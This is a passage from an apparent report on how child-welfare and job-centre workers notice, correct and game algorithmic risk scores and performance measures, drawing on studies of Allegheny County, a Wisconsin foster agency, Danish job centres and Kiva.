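Staff also changed scores for reasons other than pay. CANS covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so it can miss a problem that everyone involved knows is coming. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop work to look after the child, so staff raised the scores in advance. In other cases the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no places, and staff changed the scores so that the child could go to a group home or foster family less able to meet the child's needs.

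Some of this is gaming, since it raises the recorded level of need when the child's needs haven't changed. But the holiday case arguably made the result more accurate. Saxena and Guha call such changes "repair work", because staff use them to make a badly fitting system work for families. An agency that banned these changes would stop the exaggeration but also lose the corrections, and it might lose foster homes as well.

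Newer caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise CANS scores without attracting attention. Two data specialists told Saxena and colleagues that caseworkers' annual appraisals depended partly on submitting CANS on time. The assessment is supposed to draw on interviews with teachers and others who know the child, but caseworkers with heavy caseloads often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers. The appraisal gave caseworkers a reason to finish quickly, and the specialists described nothing in it that encouraged accurate scoring.

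Both studies rely on what staff told the researchers and what happened in meetings. Neither reports how many assessments were altered or compares the scores with an independent examination of the children, so the size of the problem is unknown. The second study adds little separate confirmation, because the job titles and years of experience of its 20 interviewees match those in the first, which suggests they are the same people. Still, staff were describing conduct that could get them into trouble, and it is hard to see why so many would invent it.

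The agency's leaders had learned from this kind of behaviour. They had developed their own tool, the Seven Essential Ingredients, which teams use to discuss a child's trauma and track progress in seven areas. They refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number. Staff liked this tool much better than CANS, but the absence of a payment or an index may be only part of the reason, because the tool also came with training and regular meetings with experienced colleagues.

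### What a manager's dashboard would show

In the second example of Weitzner's model, the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. High-skilled workers override it in 26 percent of cases and are right in 69 percent of those overrides. Low-skilled workers override it in about 24 percent of cases and are right in only 27 percent of those. A manager who saw only each worker's override rate would see little difference between the two groups. If she praised staff for overriding the algorithm, she would encourage the wrong overrides along with the right ones.

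The dashboard can also change the behaviour it records. If an office like the one in Almog's experiment showed managers everyone's reliance, they might see workers accept the algorithm's answer in 56 percent of disagreements, but they couldn't know that the figure would have been 64 percent if nobody had been looking. Accuracy would also be lower, at 76 percent, but managers couldn't recognise the loss without an earlier figure or a comparison group. Almog could detect it only because he had randomly kept some workers' reliance private.

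At the Wisconsin agency, a dashboard of completed forms would have shown the permanency tool in use at all 40 meetings the researcher attended. For CANS, it might show assessments arriving on time and caseworkers accepting the algorithm's rate in every case. Suppose an honest assessment would have produced $1,100 a month, but the caseworker raised the scores until the tool returned $1,500. The log would record full agreement, as it would for a colleague who scored honestly and accepted the result. But the caseworker chose the amount first and then the scores to produce it, so her agreement doesn't show how much she relied on the algorithm.

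The altered scores would also distort everything else the manager calculates from them. Children would seem to have greater needs than they do, and recovering children might seem not to improve. Saxena and Guha conclude that the data no longer reflect children's real mental health needs and that some children go to services they don't need. To find out how inaccurate the scores have become, the agency could ask a clinician who doesn't know how much the foster parents are paid to reassess a random sample of children. It could also check whether scores tend to rise just after foster parents dispute a rate. It would also have to stop basing foster parents' pay on the scores, or caseworkers would still have a reason to alter them.

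## How workers notice that a measure is flawed

Caseworkers at the Wisconsin agency knew that the CANS scores were inflated because they had inflated them themselves. Allegheny's screeners found faults in their tool without such inside knowledge, even though it gave them a number with no explanation. Most of what they noticed concerned the score and the outcome it predicts, not how managers measured the screeners' work.

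The workers had little help from the county, which publishes documents about the model online but deliberately told staff very little about it, so that they couldn't steer the score by changing what they entered. Kawakami and colleagues found that most staff remembered only brief training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and read the result. One screener asked her interviewer how the tool worked.

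### Comparing the score with the case

A screener often starts from something she knows that the score leaves out, such as the father in jail who had no contact with the child. Repeated reports also raise the score whatever the caller's motive. One screener said that parents in a custody battle can report each other until the tool recommends an investigation, regardless of the allegations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), which draws on the same hotline visits, describes a divorced couple who had reported each other three times. None of the reports had turned out to have substance, and the screener thought they were probably retaliation.

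In another case, a judge had told the county to look into a family after their child appeared at a juvenile probation hearing. The screener saw that the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and predicted a high score. The tool returned 20, the maximum. She wanted to close the report anyway, because the child was already in custody and she saw no use in an investigation.

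These screeners asked why a record existed and whether the danger it pointed to was still present. One of them set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life. The model's data included the criminal history but not this apparent change in the parent's life.

### Guessing the score and running it again

The screener who predicted the high score had colleagues who made a game of predicting scores. They would research a family, bet on the score and then run the tool. Their guesses were often right. When a guess was wrong, they knew that either they had misunderstood the tool or it had made a mistake, but they couldn't tell which. They worked in one room and talked about odd scores across the desks, so everyone could learn about a score that had surprised one of them.

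Some staff also tested how much a relative's records affected the score by running the tool with and without that person. For example, if the score were 9 without the father and 17 with him, and nothing else had changed, his records would account for the 8-point difference. The worker could then consider whether he had anything to do with the child's safety. One screener described a mother with no history at the agency whose report became an automatic screen-in as soon as staff added the father, because he had children with other women who had long histories there.

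The method has limits. The tool reads saved case records, so staff can't change much without making those records less accurate. The first version displayed only the highest score of any child in the report, which could hide a change in a sibling's risk. One supervisor also saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs, although she had apparently changed nothing. If scores can move like that, a worker should run the same version twice before attributing a difference to the father.

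Screeners wanted the software to make such experiments easier. One asked for a way to remove items from the calculation and see what score the family would get without them.

### Questioning what the tool predicts

Staff also compared the tool's target, removal from home within two years, with what they had to decide. On the phone they asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had problems with drugs or alcohol, which are questions about the next few days. Some staff rejected the idea of screening on long-term risk. Others accepted the county's aim of doing so in principle, but didn't know how to combine a two-year forecast with a decision about what to do that night.

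Five screeners and two supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that a repeat report, the target the county dropped in 2018, was a poor sign of abuse. One supervisor explained that someone might report a mother for smoking near her newborn and later report her for beating her ten-year-old. The later report doesn't show that the county was wrong to close the earlier one. Four screeners and a supervisor also objected to removal as a measure. A teenager may refuse to go home after an argument, and if the police take custody of him, a court has to place him somewhere, even though nobody has abused him. Other children are in danger in their families, but removing them would be the wrong response.

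One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the risk of removal was bound to rise with the agency's involvement "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". She had noticed that an investigation can help bring about the outcome the tool predicts, a problem that statisticians describe more formally.

The county had surveyed staff on how confident they were that the tool could assess the risk of a repeat report or a removal. Their answers were lukewarm. But a screener who was completely confident in those predictions could still have thought they were the wrong ones to make, and she couldn't have said so in her answer to that question.

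Hotline staff also learned something about the effects of their decisions from the caseworkers' complaints, but this feedback is one-sided. Caseworkers meet only the families whom the hotline sends on, so they can identify needless investigations but not reports that the hotline should have kept open. A supervisor who listened only to caseworkers would conclude that the hotline sent on too many families.

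### Questions to put to any measure

Workers can ask the same questions about a measure of their own performance. The last column of this table applies them to the override rate, though staff in the study did not work through such a list.

| Question | What Allegheny staff noticed | The same question about the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| What do I know that it leaves out? | The father whose record raised the score was in jail | It leaves out the supervisor's reason for closing the report |
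| What makes it go up or down? | The score changed when they left one relative out | It goes up when a supervisor closes a high-risk report, but not when she investigates a low-scoring one |
| Does it match the decision I have to make? | A forecast of removal doesn't show whether a child is safe tonight | It shows agreement with the tool, not whether the family needed a visit |
| Can we bring about the result ourselves? | The agency's own involvement makes removal more likely | Staff can lower it by giving in |
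| Who sees what happens next? | Caseworkers complained about needless investigations | Caseworkers see the visits that follow when staff give in |

A worker who asks these questions may still get the answers wrong. A screener may dismiss a repeat report as retaliation when the child is in danger, or set aside an old conviction that mattered. To find out whether staff correct the tool's errors, researchers need cases where the tool is known to have been wrong.

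### Decisions made with miscalculated scores

No agency could ethically show staff wrong scores on purpose, but a software fault in the Allegheny tool produced such cases by accident. From August 2016 to December 2017, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen often displayed a different score from the one the model should have produced, though the difference was usually small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

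Among reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest, so they were not simply following the displayed score. The county opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families it investigated in this range, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to treat the reports differently.

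Staff were also somewhat less likely to follow a mandatory screen-in label that the software had displayed by mistake. They investigated 57 percent of these reports, compared with 66 percent of all reports that displayed the label. For scores that were too high but below the mandatory range, the researchers found no such clear pattern.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the fault in a later working paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and qualified the result. This time they allowed for the time of year, the screener and the type of allegation. They also found that the fault did not affect families at random, because they could partly predict from a family's records whether its score would be wrong. Under-scored families may therefore have differed from others in ways that were obvious on the phone. A screener who investigated one of them may have been reacting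 to an alarming call, without suspecting that the score was wrong.

The working paper has far more evidence about missing labels than about mistaken ones. In 1,958 reports the software failed to display the mandatory screen-in label, and staff investigated these about as often as reports that carried it. Only 41 reports carried the label by mistake. Staff seem to have investigated these more often than similar reports without it, and the county was less likely to find grounds for services or a reopened case. With so few reports this is only weak evidence, but it fits what staff said about the pressure to accept mandatory screen-ins. It is also compatible with the 57 percent, since a mistaken label may have had less influence than a correct one and still have led to some needless investigations.

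Both analyses are good evidence that screeners kept using what they knew about a family after the tool arrived, but weaker evidence that screeners can recognise a faulty tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the software had displayed the data behind each score, so staff apparently corrected individual decisions without discovering what had gone wrong. The researchers also judged each displayed score against the model's own recalculated score, which reveals errors in the arithmetic but not a poor choice of what to predict.

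Experience may also have helped. Staff could look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned to do so before the tool existed. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Nobody has tested whether these four would have caught as many of the errors.

### Racial disparity with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues examined a suspected fault in the model itself. Several screeners thought the tool scored Black families too high because people report them more often and public agencies hold more records about them. If staff corrected for this, the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children should have been smaller than the tool alone would have produced.

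The researchers analyzed decisions made between August 2016 and May 2018, with one record for each child in each report, and excluded reports on which staff had no choice. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule that the county investigate every report scoring 15 or more. They used corrected scores, so the software fault doesn't affect the result for the algorithm alone.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference, in percentage points |
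|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Algorithm alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71.0% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool, same period | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The choice of 15 matters because it gives the algorithm alone almost the largest disparity of any cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose it because the screen labelled such scores high risk and because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered. But staff decisions showed a smaller disparity than the algorithm alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20. In April 2022 the county sent the researchers updated data and new instructions for preparing it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The main results held, although some minor ones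 changed.

Fogliato and colleagues found a similar result by counting reports instead of children. Staff who had the tool investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of the others. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but picked those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. The studies disagree more about what changed after the county introduced the tool. The share of cases investigated rose in Cheng and colleagues' data, stayed at about 45 percent in the 2020 study and fell from 63 to 57 percent in the working paper. Because the studies count and exclude cases differently, the comparison between staff and algorithm is more reliable than any claim about the tool's effect on the hotline.

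In the working paper, the disparity was about 9 points both before and after the county introduced the tool. Cheng and colleagues found a slightly smaller disparity afterwards but did not attribute the decrease to the tool, because the county introduced it everywhere at once while other policies were also changing. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, provides better evidence of a tool's effect on disparity. Access to an algorithm's score reduced the racial disparity in investigations among children with low scores. Workers and scores may therefore correct some of each other's errors.

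A smaller disparity doesn't prove that decisions were better. If children in one group really were in danger more often, the county should have investigated more of them, and Cheng and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference was justified. By the tool's own standard, the algorithm alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, and staff were right for 46.5 percent. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. But staff objected to treating either outcome as a sign of abuse, and the decision whether to investigate affects both. An agency that graded its screeners this way would penalise them for many of the disagreements with the algorithm that reduced the disparity.

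It is also unclear how much staff reduced the disparity by noticing a racial bias. Four screeners and three supervisors said they didn't base decisions on race. Five screeners said they considered a family's race when judging whether a report might be biased. One of them had a report about a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had known for years that the family wasn't bringing him in, and the screener believed the dentist had said nothing because the boy was white. A supervisor called the smaller disparity "not the intention, just the outcome" of looking at everything in the file.

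Staff gave these explanations in 2021, at least three years after the decisions. The researchers also showed staff the disparity figures before asking about them, which may have encouraged staff to find a reason for a result that reflected well on them. Staff and the algorithm clearly decided differently, but the interviews can only suggest why.

### Where workers were wrong

Workers' theories about the model were less reliable than their knowledge of families. Kawakami and colleagues compared what staff believed with the model's documentation:

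| What some staff believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children score higher | Largely correct |
| The current allegation has little or no effect | The model has used the type of allegation since 2018 |
| More people in a report always mean a higher score | More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raise it, but a larger number of children lowers it |
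| More contact with public services raises the score | Juvenile probation and treatment for substance abuse raise it, but a record of neurotic disorders slightly lowers it |
| Receiving welfare raises the score | The model has not used welfare records since November 2018 |

One screener had said that allegations made no difference to the score. While the researchers watched, she reran an earlier truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score go up.

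Some of these beliefs were out of date. Before 2018 the model left out the allegation and used welfare records. Three years after the county added the allegation type, some staff apparently still didn't know about it. They could not easily have noticed the change from the scores, because a screener sees one family at a time and families differ in dozens of ways.

It is harder to tell whether staff were right about family size. In the first version, the screen showed the highest score of any child, so adding a child could raise the displayed score even though having more children lowered each child's score. Staff may have correctly noticed that scores rose when reports listed more children but misunderstood the reason.

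A wrong explanation of a score can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a family with six children scores 19, and the screener attributes this to the number of children, discounts the score and closes the report. But the number of children lowered the score, so something else in the records must have raised it, and she has stopped looking for it. A correct belief can cause trouble too. One participant knew that allegation types affected the score and avoided entering too many of them if they would raise it unfairly. That protects a family from an inflated score but leaves an incomplete record for whoever handles the next report.

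Workers can also notice a real gap in a model's data while misunderstanding part of how the model works. One screener said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, because the second family would see private therapists. She was wrong about welfare payments, since the county says that even under the old model, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. But she was right about the missing records, because the county has records only of the mental health care it pays for, which excludes sessions with private therapists.

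Workers' estimates of scale should be treated with particular caution. A screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if the hotline followed the tool alone. Under the rule Cheng and colleagues tested, the county would have investigated about 29,500 children instead of 27,600, an increase of 7 percent. The screener was talking about a later version of the tool and may have had a lower cut-off in mind, but the difference between the two estimates is large.

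An agency can settle many of these points quickly. Someone with the documentation can check in minutes whether the number of children raises a score. It takes much longer to establish whether removal is a good proxy for harm, and on that question the screeners' objections match those that researchers have raised independently. If the county had explained the model to its staff, they could have spent less time guessing at its weights and more time on the faults that only they could see.

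### Faults in measures of the workers themselves

The software fault let researchers check staff decisions against recalculated scores, but nobody has compared workers' complaints about measures of their own performance, such as an override rate or an appraisal, with an independent judgement of their decisions. The only evidence is what staff at the Allegheny hotline, NaviHealth and the Wisconsin agency said about the measures they worked under.

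Such measures are also harder to test. A screener can quickly rerun a family's score, but she can't see how last month's appraisal would have changed if she had made one decision differently. Allegheny's staff could see how the override count affected the people around them, but not how managers used it.

Workers have more at stake when a measure is used to judge them. A supervisor with a high override rate has an obvious reason to call the rate unfair, whereas a screener gains little personally by arguing that removal is a poor target. The supervisor may still be right, and colleagues could help settle the question by rereading a sample of her decisions without knowing who made them.

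## Drawing out what a good decision means to workers

Colleagues who reread a supervisor's decisions need to know what to look for. Many experienced workers can recognise a good decision but would struggle to define one. If a team asks them what makes a decision good, they will probably say that it should be fair and put the child first. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't help a screener decide whether to close a report about a truant 15-year-old.

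It is usually easier to start from particular decisions and work towards general criteria. A team might watch workers do their jobs, go back over hard cases with them, ask them to compare pairs of decisions, show them mock-ups, and only then hold workshops to choose criteria.

### Watching work and asking in the moment

In a contextual inquiry, a researcher sits with a worker doing her normal job and asks about the work as it happens. The researchers who visited the Allegheny hotline used this method. Good questions are small and specific, such as why she opened that record or what would have changed her mind. Suppose a screener asks a caller to repeat his story, and the researcher asks why. The screener says the caller sounded rehearsed. In an interview a week later, she might not have mentioned callers' voices, because she listens for such cues without thinking about it.

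Watching people work also shows where their practice differs from their description of it, which an interview alone would miss. The Allegheny screener who said the score had never changed her recommendation later changed one in front of the researchers.

Observation can easily miss rare cases. The Allegheny researchers saw staff make 21 decisions with the tool. If one report in 200 is of a certain kind, 21 decisions have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. People may also take more care while someone is watching.

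Workers can find some knowledge hard to put into words even while they are using it. A screener may sense that something is wrong and, when asked why, give a reason that sounds acceptable but isn't what alerted her. So the researcher can note what she does as well as what she says. If she rings the school back after only some calls, the team can look for what the calls she followed up have in common.

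### Going back over hard cases

A team that can't wait for difficult cases to come in can look for them in old files, and staff may already know where to start. In *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?* (2022), a companion to their main study of the hotline, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues describe an Allegheny screener who kept a list of reports that had made her curious and sometimes looked up what had happened.

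In a review session, everyone reads each file as it stood when the decision was made. Each person writes down what she would have done and why before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person's opinion doesn't become the group's. The group then discusses the files they disagreed on. It helps to ask what fact would change someone's mind. If a screener says she would close the report if she knew the grandmother really lived in the house, then a good decision includes checking who lives there. As in peer review, the team should keep the outcome hidden until the end.

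These sessions show where competent colleagues disagree, but they provide little information about routine work. Criteria drawn only from hard cases might leave out the need to deal promptly with easy ones. A file also contains only what somebody chose to write down.

Caseworkers in Danish job centres deliberately keep some of what they know out of the record. They sort unemployed people into official "match groups", which determine a person's benefits and rights, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's *Research suggests that predictive modelling is not a good replacement*. *We would never write that down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied the informal categories that caseworkers use to make people fit the official ones. One caseworker explained that colleagues divided the people in group 2.3 into "light" and "heavy", a distinction that the official record did not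 show. The light ones might manage a part-time job, while illness, behaviour or other circumstances made work unrealistic for the heavy ones.

A reviewer who saw only the files might conclude that caseworkers treated identical people differently. Petersen and colleagues found that it was possible to document the informal categories, but caseworkers saw them as at odds with the stable explanations an official record requires. So these workers could put their knowledge into words but had reason not to write it down. To learn about it, a team would have to ask in private and agree beforehand where the answers would go.

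### Comparing two decisions

Most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to define "good". A team can show a worker two decisions on similar reports and ask which she would rather have made. In an invented example, two screeners each closed a report about a boy missing school. One first phoned the school and learned that he had been having dental treatment. The other closed it after two minutes with the note "no safety concerns". Most workers would probably prefer the first.

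The team then changes one detail, so that the phone calls take an hour while a report about a toddler waits. If some workers switch to the two-minute decision, they evidently care about the delay to other families, and the team can vary the wait to see how long it must be before they switch. This works even for a worker who can't explain her preference, because her choice shows it.

Twenty decisions make 190 possible pairs, so the team has to choose which to show. A worker may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because she is tired or is judging each pair by a different standard. The team would have to ask her why.

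Some workers may object to the whole exercise. Kawakami and colleagues showed hotline staff a mock-up that listed the outcomes of three similar past cases beside the current one. One supervisor said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." A screener doubted that the details shown were the ones that determine whether a child goes into care. Both objected to using one family's history to predict another's future. Comparing how two screeners handled their reports doesn't require that kind of prediction, but a short description can still leave out something important. When a worker answers "it depends", the team should ask what it depends on, since the answer may be a criterion the team has overlooked.

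### Reacting to mock-ups

A mock-up can be a drawing of a screen, a sample report or a short comic strip about a worker using a new tool. It gives people something definite to criticise before anyone builds it. Kawakami and colleagues presented ten ideas for changing the Allegheny tool to 12 of the hotline's screeners and supervisors, with drawings for seven of them. They had prepared three ideas before their first visit and developed the rest from what they saw and heard there. Staff took part during working hours, and not everyone discussed every idea. The paper gives these counts of people who expected an idea to be at least somewhat helpful:

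| Idea | Expected it to help |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove information from the score's calculation | 8 of 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| Show which factors the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show the outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

With so few people, the reasons are more useful than the counts. Several workers wanted to see the factors behind a score to help them justify a decision to colleagues or a supervisor. Danish caseworkers similarly told Ammitzbøll Flügge and colleagues that they valued AI that would strengthen their argument to management when a case needed extra resources, or back up their choice of a job placement programme when they spoke with an unemployed person. For these workers, being able to defend a decision appears to be part of what makes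 it good. But a worker can also build a persuasive case for a bad decision, so an agency could not use defensibility as its only criterion.

One Allegheny mock-up measured decision quality by comparing each decision with what happened later, such as whether the child went into care or someone reported the family again. Three workers suggested improvements. A screener said that staff investigate a family partly in the hope of keeping the child out of care, so a later placement doesn't prove that the investigation was a good decision. She also said that placement could be a good result for a child in a severe situation. She wanted the measure to include positive feedback, since it covered only outcomes usually considered bad.

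A supervisor worried about events nobody could have predicted, such as a single mother dying long after the decision, and proposed counting only placements and new reports within 90 days. A screener wanted to see where supervisors had departed from screeners' recommendations.

The 90-day limit is specific enough for an agency to test, but it would exclude harm to a child on day 91, and it keeps the two outcomes that other staff had criticised. The suggestion also illustrates a weakness of mock-ups: people may adjust what they are shown when they would have designed something different from scratch. If the drawing had shown comments from a peer reviewer, the supervisor might have talked about reviewers.

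Mock-ups can also bring in people who doubt they have anything to contribute. Two screeners were at first reluctant to choose what the tool should consider, because they feared they didn't know enough or would make biased choices. They became interested when they saw a drawing of how the tool might work.

Reactions to the idea of feedback depended on who might see it. Although the researchers asked staff to imagine that the feedback was confidential and for their benefit alone, a screener and a supervisor still feared that managers would see it and use it against them. The supervisor added that a case was out of their hands once it left the call centre. The screener who had criticised placements, by contrast, was enthusiastic and imagined colleagues competing to be the best worker. Asking only whether feedback would be useful might have missed the fear of surveillance, which gives workers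 a reason to favour measures that are unlikely to expose their mistakes.

The Allegheny ideas remained drawings and descriptions, so the study shows what staff thought they would want, which may differ from what they would use. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a working prototype with social service practitioners in a Southeast Asian country. The researchers began with two workshops for 27 practitioners from two agencies. Participants spent about five minutes on each question writing ideas on sticky notes, then grouped similar ones on a board. The researchers used the results to build a tool that turned case notes into formal reports, assessments and plans for helping a client. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI.

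Six months later, another 24 practitioners from one of the agencies, which works with families, brought in anonymised files from recent clients. In groups of two to four, they talked through how they would use the tool and compared its drafts with their own work. The study was about the uses and risks of such tools, and nobody asked the practitioners to write a list of criteria for good casework. But their objections show what some of those criteria would be:

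- **Safety comes first.** One worker read an assessment of a conflict within a family and asked, "Where is the violence?" Others called the prevention of immediate harm non-negotiable.
- **The plan has to suit the client.** The tool suggested a family therapy workshop for someone who was reluctant to accept outside help. For another client it suggested a talking therapy that the worker thought was too intellectually demanding.
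- **The plan has to suit the place.** A senior worker knew which parenting workshops were available locally and how they ran. The tool did not.

If asked to define a good plan, the practitioners might not have mentioned the second or third point, because they take such things for granted. A newer model might not leave out the violence, but the practitioners would still expect an assessment to mention it.

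This method works only if the reader can see what is wrong with the draft. A senior worker worried that junior colleagues would not recognise a weak draft, and junior workers especially welcomed the tool's guidance on tasks they were less familiar with. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence of a draft's quality than an experienced colleague's. The practitioners were also judging software, and they might be gentler with a colleague's work or apply different standards if someone were going to judge their own.

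### Questioning the goal at Danish job centres

People who mock up a measure usually take the service's goal for granted. In *Shifting concepts of value* (2020), Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt examined that assumption in Danish job centres. Denmark's labour market agency had introduced an algorithm to predict who was at risk of long-term unemployment. It estimated how long each person would stay on benefits by comparing them with others of similar age, education, income, ethnicity and medical history, among other factors.

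The job consultants in the study worried about how the prediction would affect their own judgement, particularly of vulnerable people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*. The researchers questioned whether finding a job is always the right goal for someone who comes to a job centre. They suggested that a better goal for the most vulnerable people may be to establish quickly what will happen and when.

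The choice of goal would change which consultant looks better. Suppose one consultant helps six healthy people into work, some of whom would have found jobs anyway. Another spends the same month on four seriously ill people, giving each a clear timetable for medical assessments and a decision about support. If the job centre counted people who found jobs, the first consultant would have six successes and the second none. The second would do much better if the job centre instead measured how soon people knew what to expect.

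A job centre could object that taxpayers fund it to get people into work, and that consultants might prefer a goal that is easier to reach. Measuring speed could also distort decisions if consultants rushed sick people through their assessments. A team would have to settle these objections before choosing a measure, though they don't show that employment is the right goal for everyone.

The university attributes the worry about judgement to the consultants and the alternative goal to the study as a whole. Its account is therefore better evidence that the consultants doubted the prediction than that they would all have chosen the alternative goal. Holten Møller argues that consultants should have real influence over the targets of such algorithms, and acknowledges that this would be difficult and take time.

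### Choosing criteria together at Kiva

A team should have plenty of examples to discuss by the time it holds a workshop. A workshop lets people with different jobs hear each other's reasons and make choices that an interviewer couldn't make for them. It is worse at bringing out unofficial practices like the division into "heavy" and "light", because people may not want to admit to these in front of colleagues, and a confident speaker can steer the group.

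*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Kiva, an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world who have little access to banks. An algorithm recommends loans to lenders in search results and by email, which affects which borrowers get noticed. The researchers wanted to know what Kiva's staff meant by fair recommendations and how Kiva could monitor them.

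Nine employees from five departments took part between December 2024 and June 2025. Some worked on the software, while others dealt with lenders or with the local organisations that support borrowers. The researchers ran three workshops of two to four people, each with two one-hour sessions on Zoom. Participants typed into shared slides or talked while the facilitator took notes.

The first session opened with stories about times when participants had worried about fairness at work. They then considered the search results that a new lender would see. The second session was about emails to existing lenders, whose past choices Kiva knows. For each scenario, the group went through these steps:

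1. List everything that matters if the aim is to be as fair as possible to the borrower, or to the lender.
2. Choose the three most important factors and discuss how much each should count.
3. Work out how putting each factor first would affect everyone involved.
4. Describe what the search results or email would then look like.

At the end of each session, the facilitator asked participants how they would know they had achieved fairness. Participants described what would indicate success, a midpoint and failure. They also looked for the factor that would most benefit lenders at borrowers' expense, and the reverse. A child-protection agency could adapt these questions by asking screeners to describe a month in which the hotline had clearly failed. That might produce more definite answers than asking them to describe good screening.

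The discussions brought out conflicts that a list of factors would have hidden. Photographs help lenders see borrowers as people, but a clear picture of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to need. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserved attention.

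Each group managed to agree on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, which one participant explained as the number of lenders who come back to lend again, and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or almost fully funded. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues then analysed all the sessions and proposed a broader set, which they organised around three kinds of fairness:

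| Kind of fairness | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| How Kiva treats and portrays people | Borrowers' characteristics, such as age and gender; features of photographs, such as the emotion they convey; depth and quality of the information lenders get |
| How Kiva makes its choices | Characteristics of loans, such as time remaining; share of users who search compared with those who rely on recommendations; users' opinions of the algorithm |
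| Who benefits | Risk to the lender compared with impact on the borrower; feedback on whether people think the results are fair |

Lender conversion does not appear in this table, even though it was among the groups' favourites. The researchers may have had good reasons to leave it out, but workers who had chosen it could fairly ask what those were. Several entries are topics more than measures. To measure "borrowers' characteristics", someone would still have to decide what to compare, such as how often women's and men's loans reach their full amount. Participants struggled to say how Kiva could collect people's opinions about fairness.

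The groups could not combine their indicators into one overall judgement, because nobody could predict how a change in one would affect the others. For example, if Kiva shows lenders more loans like those they have already funded, they may keep lending, which brings in money for more borrowers. But borrowers in less familiar countries or trades may get less attention. One participant suggested giving each factor a weight and adjusting after seeing the results.

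Kiva may not need a single score. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend the indicators to give departments something in common to discuss, and plan to put them on a dashboard. An agency that gives each screener one annual grade would also have to decide how much each criterion counts.

The Kiva participants also differed from most frontline workers in that they were employees of a lending nonprofit helping to shape a recommender system. They weren't choosing how their own decisions would be appraised, so they could call a loan's funding rate a sign of unfairness without hurting anyone's appraisal. But a screener who helps write the criteria for her own appraisal has a reason to leave out those she expects to do badly on.

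## Turning workers' criteria into measures and testing them

An agency has to turn criteria such as "put the child's safety first" into something it can count, and the criteria can lose some of their meaning as a result. Suppose a call-screening team's workshops have produced five criteria: visit children in danger, don't visit other families, check doubtful facts, deal with urgent reports quickly, and treat callers with respect.

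### Choosing indicators

The psychologist Robert Pritchard developed a procedure for this stage, the Productivity Measurement and Enhancement System (ProMES). David (2003), in *Identifying the Factors that Contribute to the Effectiveness of the Productivity Measurement*, a dissertation that Pritchard supervised, describes how it works:

1. A design team, typically of five to eight people, agrees on the unit's objectives. It includes workers and supervisors from the unit, upper management, and one or two facilitators who know the method.
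2. The team chooses indicators, which are quantities that show how well the unit meets each objective.
3. For each indicator, the team draws a curve that shows how much each level of performance is worth to the organisation.
4. Management approves the system, and the unit collects baseline figures.
5. The unit then gets regular reports with a score for each indicator and an overall score, and holds meetings to discuss how to improve.

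The theory behind ProMES is that people put effort into a task when they can see how it changes their results and how others will value those results. Units that adopted ProMES have usually become more productive, though the gains have varied widely.

At the imagined hotline, four screeners, a supervisor, a manager and a facilitator form the design team. They choose these indicators:

| Criterion | Indicator |
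|---|---|
| Children in danger get a visit | Share of dangerous cases that the team sends for investigation |
| Other families do not | Share of safe cases that the team closes |
| Screeners check doubtful facts | Share of reports on which a screener makes a follow-up call before deciding |
| Urgent reports don't wait | Share of urgent reports that the team decides within an hour |
| Screeners treat callers with respect | None |

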